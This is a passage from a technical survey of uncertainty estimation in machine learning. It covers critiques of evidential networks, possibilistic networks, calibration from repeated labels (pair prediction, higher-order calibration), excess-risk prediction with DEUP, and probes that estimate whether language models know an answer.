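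Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis rely on this argument for a model of clicks on search results. The model treats the probability of a click as the probability that the user looks at a position times the probability that the item there is attractive. A click rate of 10 percent might mean that half of users look and a fifth of those click, or that a fifth look and half of those click, so the data can fail to determine either probability. The model gives each probability its own Dirichlet distribution over two outcomes. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis concede that their training objective is highest when all of these distributions collapse to single points, much as in the theorem of Jürgens and colleagues. They still report that the model captures epistemic uncertainty on unseen data.

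Calling the method a heuristic does not refute any of the theorems. It replaces the claim that the numbers measure epistemic uncertainty with the weaker claim that they tend to rise and fall with it. The weaker claim may well be true in a given application, but it needs to be tested there, with tests that cover the inputs for which someone plans to rely on the numbers.

### Reformulations from 2025 and 2026

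Liu and colleagues recently tried to justify the method by interpreting it as *tempered* Bayesian inference, in which each observation counts as τ observations. A single label of "rabbit" then updates Dir(1, 1) to Dir(1 + τ, 1), and the regularized loss fits the network's output to this posterior, with τ = 1/λ. This gives the loss the Bayesian derivation that critics said it lacked. It also shows that the trouble comes from the designer choosing how many times to count each label.

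Liu and colleagues accept that evidential uncertainty does not vanish as data accumulate, and they reclassify it as *distributional* rather than epistemic. They divide uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty concerns the outcome given the class probabilities, distributional uncertainty concerns the class probabilities given the weights, and epistemic uncertainty concerns the weights given the data. An evidential network has one setting of the weights, so on this division it represents distributional but not epistemic uncertainty. This resolves the contradiction between the name and the behaviour, but it concedes the critics' main point.

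In support, they show that K/S and its generalizations closely follow the mutual information and the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, while an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty changes differently as images become more corrupted. The first result is close to a mathematical necessity because, for large S, mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2S) and the variance also shrinks in proportion to 1/S. The second result is more informative because it is direct evidence that evidential networks and ensembles measure different things.

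They also propose a version of the method that adjusts τ during training according to the average total S on earlier passes. The adjustment does not depend on the number of labels available for similar inputs, so the objection still applies. The new version's detection results are mixed. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.926 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, compared with 0.850 for the strongest competitor. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, the area was 0.854, compared with 0.877. The new version's results also varied much more between runs.

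Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, take a more radical approach and replace probability with *possibility theory*. Here each hypothesis gets a plausibility between 0 and 1, and the most plausible hypothesis gets 1. Complete ignorance means that every hypothesis has plausibility 1, which no probability distribution can express. The plausibility of a setting of the weights depends on how well it fits the training data compared with the best setting:

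π(θ) = exp(−L(θ)) / max exp(−L(θ′))

where L is the total log loss on the training data and the maximum is over all settings θ′. The plausibility of a prediction p for an input x is then the highest plausibility of any weights that produce p at x.

This definition answers the objection that evidential networks aim at an arbitrary target. If many training examples constrain the prediction at x, any weights that give a different prediction there will fit those examples badly, so the different prediction will have low plausibility. The range of plausible predictions therefore narrows with more relevant data, as it should.

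Nobody can search through all the weights of a large network for every prediction, so Ni and colleagues assume that the network is flexible enough to output any p at one training input without affecting its fit to the others. Under this assumption, only the example's own label matters, and the plausibility of p is proportional to the probability that p gives to that label. The approximation makes training easy, but it removes the part of the definition that depends on the amount of data. If the other examples don't constrain the prediction, adding more of them cannot reduce the uncertainty about it.

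As in earlier methods, the network could still lower its loss by increasing its evidence without limit. To prevent this, a regularizer adds λ times the sum of αₖ² over the wrong classes to the loss. If people are evenly split between two labels for a drawing, and the network is free to choose its output for that drawing, the combined loss with λ = 0.001 is lowest when the two parameters add up to about 11. This total is the same whether the training data contain a hundred labels for the drawing or a million. The objection about sample size therefore still applies to the loss that the network trains on, though not to the ideal target.

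Ni and colleagues do mention an exception for when the same input appears with conflicting labels, in which case the plausibilities for the separate labels should be multiplied together. Each new label would then narrow the range, which is how a posterior behaves. But they regard such repeated inputs as rare, and their training loss treats every example separately.

The method detects unfamiliar images well. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The second kind of unfamiliar image came from CIFAR-100 for the networks trained on CIFAR-10, and from Tiny ImageNet for those trained on CIFAR-100.

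| Method | CIFAR-10: house numbers | CIFAR-10: second kind | CIFAR-100: house numbers | CIFAR-100: second kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential network | 0.791 | 0.842 | 0.562 | 0.701 |
| Best evidential variant | 0.912 | 0.884 | 0.754 | 0.806 |
| Possibilistic network | 0.917 | 0.894 | 0.733 | 0.791 |
| Ensemble | 0.869 | 0.899 | 0.751 | 0.800 |

The possibilistic network performed about as well as the best evidential variant and the ensemble, and all three clearly outperformed the original method. Like the other detection results, this shows that the network ranks inputs well, but not whether the amount of uncertainty is right.

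Pandey and colleagues address a practical fault that the other critics do not discuss. Evidence cannot be negative, so the network passes its raw outputs through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If all the raw outputs for a training example are negative, a small change in the weights has no effect on the evidence. The gradient is then exactly 0, and the network learns nothing from that example, even if it is the one the network most needs to learn from. Smoother functions reduce the problem but do not remove it, because their slopes also approach 0 as the evidence does.

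On CIFAR-100, an evidential network with ReLU and the original squared loss reached an accuracy of only about 36 percent, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary classifier. Pandey and colleagues add a term that rewards evidence for the correct class, which restores the gradient for examples that had lost it. They describe this work as "orthogonal" to the debate over what evidential uncertainty means. It answers the objection that evidential networks can be hard to train and inaccurate, but not the objections of Jürgens, Shen and their colleagues.

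In an evidential network, then, the regularizer determines the amount of epistemic uncertainty about familiar inputs, because its weight sets the number of hypothetical labels behind each prediction. For unfamiliar inputs, the uncertainty depends on how the network extrapolates, supplemented by a density model in Posterior Networks and by examples of unfamiliar data in Prior Networks.

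## Learning from several labels for the same input

One label per input carries no information about how wide an evidential network's second-order distribution should be, so the designer has to choose the width. A second, independent label for the same input provides that information. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* gives the example of X-ray scans for which a classifier predicts a 50 percent chance that the patient needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous and divide doctors evenly, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the classifier unable to tell them apart. One doctor's opinion per scan cannot distinguish these two cases, but with two opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

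### Predicting one label from another

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this observation into a training method. Each training example consists of an input x and two independent labels, y₁ and y₂, from the true label distribution for x. The network predicts y₁ from x alone, then predicts y₂ from x and y₁. The loss is the joint log loss for the pair:

−ln p̂(y₁ | x) − ln p̂(y₂ | y₁, x)

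If the network has learned the true probabilities for x, seeing y₁ cannot improve its prediction of y₂, because the labels are independent once x is fixed. If it has not, y₁ gives it useful information about y₂. The paper's title refers to an exam, where a student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's.

To see how much the clue reveals, code the labels as 0 and 1 and consider a group of inputs that the network treats alike. Let p be the true probability of label 1, which may vary within the group. For any one input, both labels are 1 with probability p². Averaging over the group gives

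Cov(y₁, y₂) = E[y₁y₂] − E[y₁]E[y₂] = E[p²] − E[p]² = Var(p)

so the covariance of two observable labels equals the variance of a probability that nobody observes. The rabbit-or-duck tables obeyed the same algebra, but there the average was over theories about one drawing. Here it is over real inputs, so anyone can check it by collecting pairs of labels.

Suppose p is 0.2 for half of the group and 0.8 for the other half. Both labels are then 1 with probability (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. Independent labels with the same average would both be 1 with probability 0.25, so the covariance is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. This equals the variance of p, which is always 0.3 from its mean of 0.5. When the first label is 1, the prediction for the second should rise from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. The total variance of a label is 0.25, which leaves 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 for the aleatoric part. This matches p(1 − p), which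 is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for every input.

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the identity to numerical outcomes, where the covariance equals the variance of the true means within the group. It also proves that using the same label twice doesn't work. In the example, two copies of one label are both 1 with probability 0.5, so their covariance is 0.25, which is the total variance. All the randomness then looks like ignorance, as it does in dyadic sampling with one label per photograph.

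### Second-order calibration

A predictor is *calibrated* if its prediction for each group of inputs equals the average of the true label distributions in that group. Johnson and colleagues call it *second-order calibrated* if it also gives the correct variances and covariances of the true probabilities within each group. They prove in Theorem 3.2 that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration when predicting pairs of labels for the same input. The marginal prediction and covariance computed from a calibrated pair predictor are second-order calibrated, and every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair predictor. The proof applies the covariance identity to each pair of classes.

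The theorem replaces a problem about hidden probabilities with one about observable pairs, for which log loss is a proper score. After training, the epistemic variance for a label y takes only two predictions to compute:

V(y | x) = p̂(y | x) · [p̂(y | y, x) − p̂(y | x)]

In the example, this is 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 0.09. The second prediction uses a candidate answer in place of a real first label, so the network needs no labels at test time. (Researchers also feed language models their own answers in this way.)

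If the network is calibrated on pairs, V equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction β of inputs have a gap of √(V/β) or more. If V is 0.0005, the prediction is within 0.1 of the truth for at least 95 percent of inputs. If V is 0.09, the limit for 95 percent of inputs is 1.3, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

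Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues also give a correction that uses a held-out set of pairs. For labels coded as 0 and 1 and any prediction p̂,

E[(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) | x] = (p − p̂)²

because the two labels are independent given x. A single label gives E[(y − p̂)² | x] = (p − p̂)² + p(1 − p), which mixes the network's error with the randomness of the label. The correction compares the products with the reported variances on the held-out set and widens the intervals accordingly. It assumes nothing about the form of the true probabilities or the quality of the network, though a poor variance estimate leads to wide intervals.

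Single labels cannot provide such intervals. Johnson and colleagues cite Barber's proof that, if no input appears twice, any assumption-free interval that reliably contains p must also reliably contain the label. For a fair coin, the interval would usually have to stretch from 0 to 1.

### What calibration does not promise for one input

Second-order calibration is a property of groups of inputs. Suppose a network cannot distinguish 99 fair coins from one two-headed coin. Across the group, the probability of heads has a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of about 0.05, and a calibrated network outputs both values. They are accurate for the group, but the prediction for the two-headed coin is off by 0.495, and nothing in the output identifies that coin. The 95 percent guarantee still holds because the exception is only 1 percent of the group.

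A predictor can also be calibrated but useless, such as a network that ignores its input and is second-order calibrated because it reports the mean and variance of p over the whole population. Calibration on one distribution of inputs also does not guarantee calibration on another. A network trained on pairs of labels for rabbits and ducks has no pairs from which to learn how wrong its predictions about cats are.

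### Tests on images, digits and a frozen lake

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has more than 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They used half the photographs for training and validation and the other half to compare each method's reported variance with its actual squared error. A harder version of the task added more classes and scrambled the centre of each image. All numbers are sums over classes, and the ideal calibration error is 0.

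| Method | Calibration error of the variance | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error, harder task | Reported variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.134 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.377 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.112 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
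| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance did not change. Its members presumably made similar mistakes, and the variance measures only how much they disagree. Pair prediction's uncertainty estimate tracked the increase in error, and its predictions were about as accurate as those of an ordinary network of the same design.

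The comparison favours pair prediction in one respect, because the other methods trained on the same labels as separate examples, and their losses did not use the fact that two labels belonged to one photograph. The test photographs also came from the same source as the training ones, which is the setting the theory covers. Even in this setting, the networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, so Johnson and colleagues added a small penalty to discourage them.

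In another experiment, a language model with 19 million parameters learned to make varied true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Johnson and colleagues wanted to detect statements that the true process would never produce. Their confidence score for a statement y is

C(y | x) = p̂(y | x) / p̂(y | y, x)

For a calibrated model, C equals E[p]²/E[p²], where p is the true probability of the statement. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, p is above zero for at least a fraction C of the inputs in the group, so the statement is certain to be false (p = 0) for at most a fraction 1 − C. If the model gives all ten digits equal probability, C should be about 0.1 for the statement that the digit is six and about 0.5 for the statement that it is even.

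For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, "That's an even number" scored 0.53 and "Sure, that's six" scored 0.25. For digit 236, which it had learned, "That's eight" scored about 1. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. Some malformed or mistaken statements scored in the thousands, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting statements that score far from 1 in either direction. With this rule, the model could give more answers at a lower error rate than with three common filters, including one that clusters answers by meaning.

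The last experiment, on safe actions, used expert demonstrators who crossed a frozen lake and always avoided a weak patch of ice. The network received the patch's location only half of the time. Each training pair contained two demonstrations with the patch in the same place. When the location was hidden, an ordinary imitator would have crossed at random, because every expert in its training data had crossed safely. The confidence filter rejected paths across the lake and kept those around it. This worked because one expert's path helped predict another's.

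### More than two labels

Two labels per input identify the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not the shape of their distribution. For example, the group in which p is 0.2 or 0.8 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, and so does a group of coins that are 64 percent fair, 18 percent two-headed and 18 percent two-tailed. Even three tosses per coin cannot distinguish the two groups, because both distributions are symmetric. With four tosses, the probability of four heads is 0.206 in the first group and 0.220 in the second. The expected variance of a single toss is 0.16 in both groups, but the average entropy is 0.72 bits in the first and 0.64 bits in the second.

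*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* generalizes the method to k independent labels per input, together called a *k-snapshot*. A predictor is *kth-order calibrated* if its predicted distribution of snapshots matches the real one in each group. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and pair prediction is k = 2. As k grows, kth-order calibration approaches full *higher-order calibration*, the first section's condition for correct aleatoric estimates. Under full higher-order calibration, a region with 90 percent of the probability in the predicted second-order distribution also contains the true label distribution for 90 percent of the group's inputs.

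With two classes, perfect kth-order calibration gives the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. Two labels per input are therefore enough for the variance formula, but the entropy formula needs more. The general bound on the remaining error is the number of classes divided by 2√k, so halving the bound requires four times as many labels per input.

The simplest method for this starts with an ordinary classifier and needs no retraining. It groups inputs that receive similar predictions. For each of a sample of inputs in a group, it collects k labels and turns them into a list of class frequencies. Together, these lists serve as the second-order distribution for every input in the group.

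The number of inputs needed grows with the number of different snapshots. There are only k + 1 snapshots for two classes, but for ten classes there are 55 with k = 2 and 92,378 with k = 10. According to the theorem, with ten classes and two labels per input, about 8,200 inputs per group are sufficient to get within a distance of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. With ten labels, the number is about 13 million. Far fewer may be enough. Experiments on CIFAR-10H produced good estimates of aleatoric uncertainty with 5,000 photographs spread over 100 groups.

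The table gives the average error of those estimates, measured by entropy. FER+ contains about 36,000 pictures of faces, each with ten human judgments of the emotion shown. "Direct training" means training the network to predict the snapshots themselves.

| Labels per image | CIFAR-10H, grouping method | FER+, grouping method | FER+, direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
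| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 | 0.418 |
| 4 | – | 0.139 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.158 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 | – |
| 50 | 0.026 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10H, an ensemble scored 0.308 and an epinet 0.307, so two labels gave no advantage on this measure. One likely reason is that class frequencies from two labels understate entropy. When people are evenly split on an image, its two labels agree half the time, and the image then looks completely unambiguous. The result for 50 labels is probably too favorable, because the experimenters calculated the "true" distributions from roughly 50 labels per image, so those distributions have similar sampling error.

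Repeated labels can also correct the uncertainty estimates of other methods. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct any two-class predictor that reports a mean and a variance. The method uses held-out pairs of labels for the same input, y₁ and y₂, to estimate the averages of y₁ and y₁y₂ for each report. It then replaces the reported mean and variance with values calculated from these averages. If an ensemble reports a variance of 0.01 for inputs whose averages are 0.5 and 0.34, the corrected variance is 0.34 − 0.5² = 0.09. The paper proves that, after adding a little random noise to the reports, the calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs. Without some smoothing of this kind, more data may not reduce the error in the worst case. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a related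 test of whether reported epistemic uncertainty matches the spread of predictions around the truth.

### Where repeated labels exist

Crowd annotation is the most obvious source of multiple labels, since several people can label the same image independently. Experimental science is another source, as Foglia and colleagues point out that researchers commonly repeat measurements to estimate error bounds. When a small model learns to imitate a large one, the large model can supply as many labels per input as the budget allows. The uncertainty estimate then describes how well the small model has learned the large model's answers, which may be wrong.

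An outcome that happens only once cannot provide several labels for the same input. A patient's health outcome, for example, cannot be observed again under identical conditions, and a second doctor's opinion shows what doctors think, not what happens to the patient. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* acknowledges this limitation but argues that it is inherent in the problem, because single labels cannot separate the two X-ray scenarios.

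Taking the second label from a similar case instead of the same one changes what the method measures. In the drawer of two-headed and two-tailed coins, two tosses of one coin always agree, so their covariance is 0.25 and all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. If the tosses come from two randomly chosen coins, their covariance is 0 and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Johnson and colleagues describe the true input as whatever information makes the two labels independent, even if the network never receives it. They see this as a strength, because the way people collect the labels then defines what the network could have known. It also means that if annotators share a mistaken belief, their labels will agree and the method will treat the belief as part of the truth.

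Pair prediction and higher-order calibration rely on repeated labels for information about epistemic uncertainty. These labels show how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that the network treats alike.

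## Predicting excess loss directly

A network's mistakes on new data, like repeated labels, contain information about its epistemic uncertainty, and a second network can learn to predict those mistakes. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea into direct epistemic uncertainty prediction.

They measure epistemic uncertainty by the *excess risk*, which is the main predictor's expected loss at an input minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach there:

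excess(x) = R(x) − A(x)

The lowest achievable loss, A(x), comes from randomness in the outcome, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. For squared loss, A(x) is the variance of the noise, and the excess loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean.

Suppose the outcome at some input is 2.1 or 3.1 with equal probability. The true mean is 2.6 and the noise variance is 0.25. If the main predictor outputs 2.0, its squared error is either 0.01 or 1.21, so its expected loss is 0.61. Predicting 2.6 would give an expected loss of 0.25, so the excess is 0.36, which is (2.6 − 2.0)².

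For log loss, A(x) is the entropy of the true label probabilities, and the excess is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones. If people are evenly split on whether a drawing shows a rabbit, and a classifier gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.9, its expected loss is 1.20 nats. The entropy is 0.69 of that, and the excess is the remaining 0.51.

Nobody can observe R(x) or A(x) directly. DEUP trains an error predictor e(x) to estimate R(x), gets an estimate a(x) of A(x) from elsewhere, and uses e(x) − a(x) as the epistemic uncertainty.

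### Collecting the errors

With a fixed dataset, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train the main predictor on the training set.
2. Run it on held-out examples and record its loss on each.
3. Train the error predictor, with squared loss, to predict these losses from the inputs.
4. Subtract a(x).

Squared loss is the right choice in the third step because the mean minimizes it. At the input above, the recorded losses are 0.01 and 1.21 equally often, so their mean, 0.61, is the best single prediction. The examples must be held out because the main predictor has adapted to its training examples, so its errors on them are too small.

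Lahlou and colleagues describe three ways to choose a(x). If the outcomes have no noise, a(x) is 0. If an experimenter can measure the same input more than once, the variance of the measurements estimates a(x). With two measurements, half their squared difference is correct on average. In the example, it is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages to 0.25. If neither applies, one can still set a(x) to 0 and treat the total error as a cautious upper estimate, but this is reasonable for ranking inputs only if the noise is about the same everywhere.

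In an interactive setting, a learner chooses which input to measure next and retrains after each measurement. It usually can't spare any data for a held-out set, but every new point is held out until the learner trains on it. The learner can therefore record the main predictor's loss on each new point before adding it to the training set. To get the first training data for the error predictor, the learner can split its initial data into parts, train the main predictor on all but one part, and record the losses on the part left out.

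Retraining the main predictor makes earlier entries in the error predictor's training data out of date. Suppose the main predictor had a squared error of 0.36 at some input, and training on that input reduced the error to 0.01. The error predictor's training data would still pair the input with 0.36. An error predictor that takes only x as input would continue to predict a large error there, and the learner would keep returning to an input it already predicts well.

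Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor other inputs, mainly the density of the training data around x and the variance at x of a model such as a Gaussian process. The record then pairs a low density and a high variance with an error of 0.36. After retraining, the density at x is higher and the variance lower, so the error predictor can output a smaller number without its weights changing. It can also apply what it has learned to points outside the learner's training data. In principle the error predictor should take the whole training set as input, and the density and variance are a short summary of it.

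### Errors that posterior variance misses

The main argument for excess risk is that it includes errors shared by every theory under consideration. Suppose the truth is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, without noise, and a learner is restricted to straight lines. With data spread evenly over the interval, the best line is flat, at y = 1/3. As the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on this line and the variance of the prediction approaches 0 at every input. But the excess risk, which can be estimated from held-out errors, approaches 0.11 at x = 0 and 0.44 at x = 1.

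A model is *misspecified* when none of its theories is true, as in this case. Lahlou and colleagues argue that this is normal in practice, because training reaches only some of the functions a network could represent.

This error is arguably not epistemic in the usual sense, because more data would never make a straight line fit a curve. Lahlou and colleagues reply that the functions a neural network can reach in training depend on the data, so new examples in a region where it fails can reduce this kind of error too. This is plausible for large networks, but it does not apply to the straight line. Excess risk is the gap between a model's expected loss and that of the best possible prediction, so it includes both error that more data would reduce and error that only a better model would.

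### Four experiments

In the first experiment, a learner searches for the highest point of an unknown function by measuring one input at a time. It favours inputs with a high predicted value or a large uncertainty. When the search started from six points on a one-dimensional function with many peaks, a standard Gaussian process did worse than choosing inputs at random. DEUP was the only method that consistently found the highest point within 56 measurements on this function and on a two-dimensional one.

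On a ten-dimensional function, DEUP again reached the highest point consistently over three runs, while the Gaussian process got stuck on lower peaks. In that test, the error predictor's only input was the Gaussian process's variance, so it predicted the same error for any two points with the same variance. The search improved because the predictor converted the variance into a realistic estimate of error, which shows how much a poorly scaled variance can harm a search.

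In the reinforcement learning experiment, an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart. The error predictor used the density of past states to estimate the error in the agent's forecasts of future reward. The agent added this estimate to the value of each action as a bonus for exploring. Over five runs, this agent lost less reward while learning than agents that explored randomly, with randomly disabled units or with a bootstrapped ensemble. Lahlou and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Because the bonus is the total predicted error, in a task with random rewards the agent would also be drawn to states where there is nothing to learn.

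In the third experiment, Lahlou and colleagues took image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. To obtain errors on unfamiliar images without outside data, they trained classifiers on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded their losses on the other two. They could calculate the loss on these images because the correct answer for each of the eight known classes was "no."

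In the fourth experiment, models predicted how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, using data from 1,385 pairs tested on one cancer cell line. The table compares DEUP with dropout (randomly disabled units), ensembles (five networks for images, three for drugs), and DUE, a method related to SNGP that applies a Gaussian process to learned features.

| Method | Images: rank correlation with actual loss | Images: AUROC for house numbers | Drugs: correlation with actual error | Drugs: outcomes inside the 68 percent intervals |
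|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 | 0.14 | 11% |
| Ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 | 0.30 | 11% |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 | 0.12 | 15% |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 | 0.47 | 36% |

DEUP ranked the house-number images by loss better than the other methods did, but it was no better than the ensemble at telling them apart from familiar images. On the drug data, its intervals were about four times as wide as the other methods' intervals, yet they contained only 36 percent of the outcomes, roughly half as many as they should have. Predicting held-out errors only reduced the overconfidence.

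An error predictor that used only the image had a rank correlation of 0.352, lower than that of DUE's variance alone. A predictor that used density and variance instead reached 0.419, but adding the image to these inputs lowered the result to 0.382. DEUP's success with images therefore depends on other uncertainty methods, which it combines and calibrates. Lahlou and colleagues say that training DEUP with density and variance takes about as much computation as training five networks.

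None of these experiments tests the subtraction of a(x). The functions in the search had no noise, the agent's bonus included any noise, and the image experiment did not account for disagreement among human labellers. The drug experiment predicted total error because it had no repeated measurements from which to estimate the noise. Lahlou and colleagues do subtract a(x) in a one-dimensional illustration with artificial noise, where they measured each training input twice. Some of the resulting uncertainty estimates were negative, although excess loss cannot be, and they recommend clipping such values in practice. They also note that noisy outcomes require more held-out errors.

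### How much depends on the noise estimate

A predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 for a fair coin and also for each new coin from the drawer of two-headed and two-tailed ones. Its log loss is 0.69 nats on every toss in both cases, so the error predictor learns the same number for both. The lowest reachable loss, a(x), is 0.69 for the fair coin and 0 for the trick coins. Only a(x) therefore distinguishes chance from ignorance, and single labels aren't enough to estimate it.

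Even with a perfect a(x), the excess is hard to estimate when it is small compared with the noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a variance of 0.25, and the prediction is off by 0.1. The excess is 0.01, but individual squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.37. Estimating the excess with a standard error of 0.005 requires roughly 5,400 held-out errors from similar inputs.

If each input has two independent outcomes, an error predictor for squared loss could train on the products in Johnson and colleagues' correction. These products average to the excess loss, so the predictor could avoid the subtraction. This is an attractive alternative when a designer already needs repeated outcomes to estimate a(x).

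### When a classifier already knows its loss

A classifier's predicted probabilities imply an estimate of its own expected loss, which is their entropy. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) proves that a separate loss predictor can improve on this estimate only if the classifier lacks *multicalibration*, which is calibration within every subgroup that a given set of tests can pick out. The reverse also holds, so finding a useful loss predictor is about as hard as finding a subgroup where the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

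The classifier that gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.9 estimates its own loss at 0.33 nats. If an error predictor finds a recognizable group of such drawings with an average loss of 1.20, only half of the labels in that group are "rabbit". Changing the prediction to 0.5 would lower the loss to 0.69, so the error predictor has found a mistake that the classifier could correct.

The predictor for the drawer of coins doesn't make this mistake. It is calibrated on every group it can distinguish, and its average loss equals the entropy of its predictions. An error predictor with the same information can't estimate the loss better than that entropy does, even though the coin predictor has no information about which way each coin will land. Held-out errors are therefore useful for detecting overconfidence, but of little use for detecting missing knowledge that a predictor's probabilities already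 reflect.

In experiments, Gollakota and colleagues also found that loss predictors worked better when the classifier had a larger multicalibration error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to classifiers that can decline to answer. It relates how well these classifiers can predict their own errors to how far they fall short of an ideal choice of questions to decline.

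### Errors that nobody has observed

An error predictor has to extrapolate to any kind of input for which it has no recorded errors. Withholding two classes of photographs helps if future unfamiliar inputs resemble a new class of photograph. For other kinds of unfamiliar input, the density and variance may fall outside the error predictor's training range, where its output depends on how it generalizes. The main model has the same problem, so DEUP moves it from one network to another.

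Predicted excess loss can miss large errors about rare outcomes, even for familiar inputs. Suppose a drug causes a severe reaction in one patient in 1,000, and a network predicts a probability of one in 10,000. The network understates the risk by a factor of ten, but its excess log loss is only 0.0014 nats. An error predictor that estimated this loss perfectly would still give almost no epistemic uncertainty, because an average over patients gives little weight to a rare event.

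Another limitation is that excess risk gives the size of an error but not its direction. In the first example, an excess of 0.36 means the true mean is 0.6 away from the prediction of 2.0, so it could be 2.6 or 1.4. That difference is crucial if a mean above 2.5 would be dangerous. An ensemble might contain a member that predicts 2.6, and a designer could work out what that member implies for each possible action. DEUP provides no alternative model to use in this way. It also can't show whether the errors at two inputs would go in the same direction, so it provides no joint prediction.

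### Asking whether a language model knows the answer

Researchers also train predictors of error for language models, usually small classifiers called *probes* that take the model's internal activations as input. Most predict whether an answer will be wrong, so they estimate total error, which equals the excess only if a perfectly informed model would always answer correctly.

In an early example from Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a 52-billion-parameter model write 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be correct. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

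On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 for separating those the model could usually answer from those it could not. Without further training, it transferred unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.606 for completing stories. Training on these tasks as well raised the AUROC to 0.881 for Python functions and 0.853 for stories. This is another example of the extrapolation problem, because the error predictor did much better on the kinds of question for which it had seen errors.

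P(IK) did change appropriately with new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18 percent to 78 percent when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer.

Kadavath and colleagues also asked whether P(IK) measures a model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. They compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only the other model did. For the second model, the corresponding averages were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it answered correctly, but the differences are small, which suggests that P(IK) largely reflects how hard a question is for any model.

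P(IK) predicts total error, and it can mislead even as a measure of knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random. It would then appear to know the answer with 75 percent probability.

### Separating the knowable from the unknowable

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) came closer to predicting excess error in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. A model's uncertainty about the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is epistemic because only one continuation is correct, whereas many continuations are reasonable after "Vänern is". To distinguish these cases, they used a larger model as a substitute for the true distribution. If a small model was uncertain about the next token and the large model was confident, they labeled the small model's uncertainty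 epistemic.

The large model's entropy stands in for a(x). If the small model is calibrated, its entropy equals its expected log loss on average, so subtracting the large model's entropy from it estimates the excess loss. Ahdritz and colleagues trained their main probes to classify tokens rather than to output this difference. They selected tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, then trained a linear probe on the small model's activations to predict whether the large model's entropy was close to 0 or in the same range. Because the small model's total uncertainty was about the same in both groups, the probe had to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

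With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended. The small model's entropy alone scored 0.54. Without retraining, the same probe scored 0.82 on code and 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings. For a smaller pair of models, with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, the score on code was only 0.67.

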